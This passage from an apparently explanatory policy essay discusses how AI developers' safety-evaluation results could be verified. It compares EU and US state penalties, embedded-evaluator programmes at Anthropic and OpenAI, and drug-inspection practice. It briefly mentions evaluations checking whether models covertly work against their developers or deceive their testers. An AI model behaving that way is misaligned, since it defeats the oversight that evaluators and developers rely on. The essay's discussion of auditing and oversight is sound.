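| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission's requests | The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of violations | Articles 87 and 101 of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Covers employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | California State Assembly; *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* |
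| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No section devoted to it, so employees would probably rely on general state law | Morrison Foerster; New York State Senate |
| Illinois's law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enhanced protections | Davis Wright Tremaine |

California and New York count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For any such company, a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue, while a fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. The state penalties alone are therefore unlikely to deter a developer that stands to gain much from a false result.

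### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. If that access includes run logs and job records, METR could carry out most of the checks described here.

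Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Pharmakinetics gave in to Bolar partly because it feared losing a customer, so the concern is reasonable even if Accenture does its work honestly.

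OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The programme that the company announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints and transcripts and, within the agreed access, choose what to look for.
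- Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
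- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's terms have been published in the most detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. But Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

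Mowshowitz argues that the programme is welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. None of the four published assignments is specifically to check whether OpenAI's past evaluation figures match the logs, though Transluce's may come close. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, which would cover this check.

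The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. To judge the risk, readers may need some details that a developer regards as trade secrets, such as how it trained a model.

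These arrangements are voluntary. Their published terms include no penalties for misleading an evaluator, although state laws forbid false public statements about catastrophic risk. The arrangements also give no new legal protection to employees who talk.

### Where the drug analogy breaks down

Inspectors could rerun an AI evaluation years later if the developer had preserved the model and the harness used to test it, because a model can be copied perfectly and the copy does not decay. This is a large advantage over drug inspections, where testing a tablet destroys it and a laboratory's retained samples can run out.

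But inspectors of AI evaluations have no equivalent of GMP, under which a missing test result is itself a violation. No settled standard specifies which runs an AI developer must keep, how many attempts a model gets, or when the developer may discard a result. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, and called the situation with groups of interacting agents "a mess."

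Models also change much faster than drugs. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. An auditor who came once a year could find that the company had already replaced the model they came to check. A developer could also make many small changes after testing without any single one producing the "substantially modified" version that requires a new report in New York.

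A drug inspector can take tablets to a government laboratory, but an AI developer has good reasons not to let a valuable and possibly dangerous model leave the building. An AI inspector would therefore probably rerun the model on the company's own computers, with help from its staff. FDA's investigators faced a similar difficulty when they had to rely on a Chinese plant's own interpreters. The inspector could supply the software that calculates the fingerprint, and could also test the released model from an ordinary customer account without telling anyone. Testing through a customer account would not work for unreleased models or for tasks that the public version refuses.

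### The debate over FDA-style regulation

Several writers have proposed going beyond inspection and requiring government approval before a developer can release a dangerous system. Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that lawsuits and criminal penalties would not be enough to deal with the harms complex algorithms cause, and that a specialist agency should review the riskiest ones before release. CNBC reports a similar argument from current critics, who compare letting AI companies write their own rules to letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance.

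Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that regulators would struggle to define the product they were approving, that the range of possible harms is poorly understood, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. They do not reject approval altogether, and suggest that better testing methods could overcome some of these problems. According to CNBC, President Trump objects because he does not want to impede an industry that is driving growth, and he prefers to let companies police themselves.

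According to a commentary from The State of AI, outside certification faces valid practical objections. Evaluators have no agreed method, no body accredits them, and standards take years to write while companies release models within weeks. Each additional person who handles a working cyberattack could also leak it. The commentary's response is that other fields also had no auditing standards until somebody wrote them.

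These objections apply more strongly to approving models than to checking reports about them. To approve a model, a regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the tests measure it. An inspector checking a reported 4 percent needs only the model, the task list and the records of how many times the developer ran the test. These could still leak, but the inspector can work on the developer's premises. If the records turned out to be false, a regulator could stop relying on the developer's other results until it had verified them, as FDA does under the AIP.
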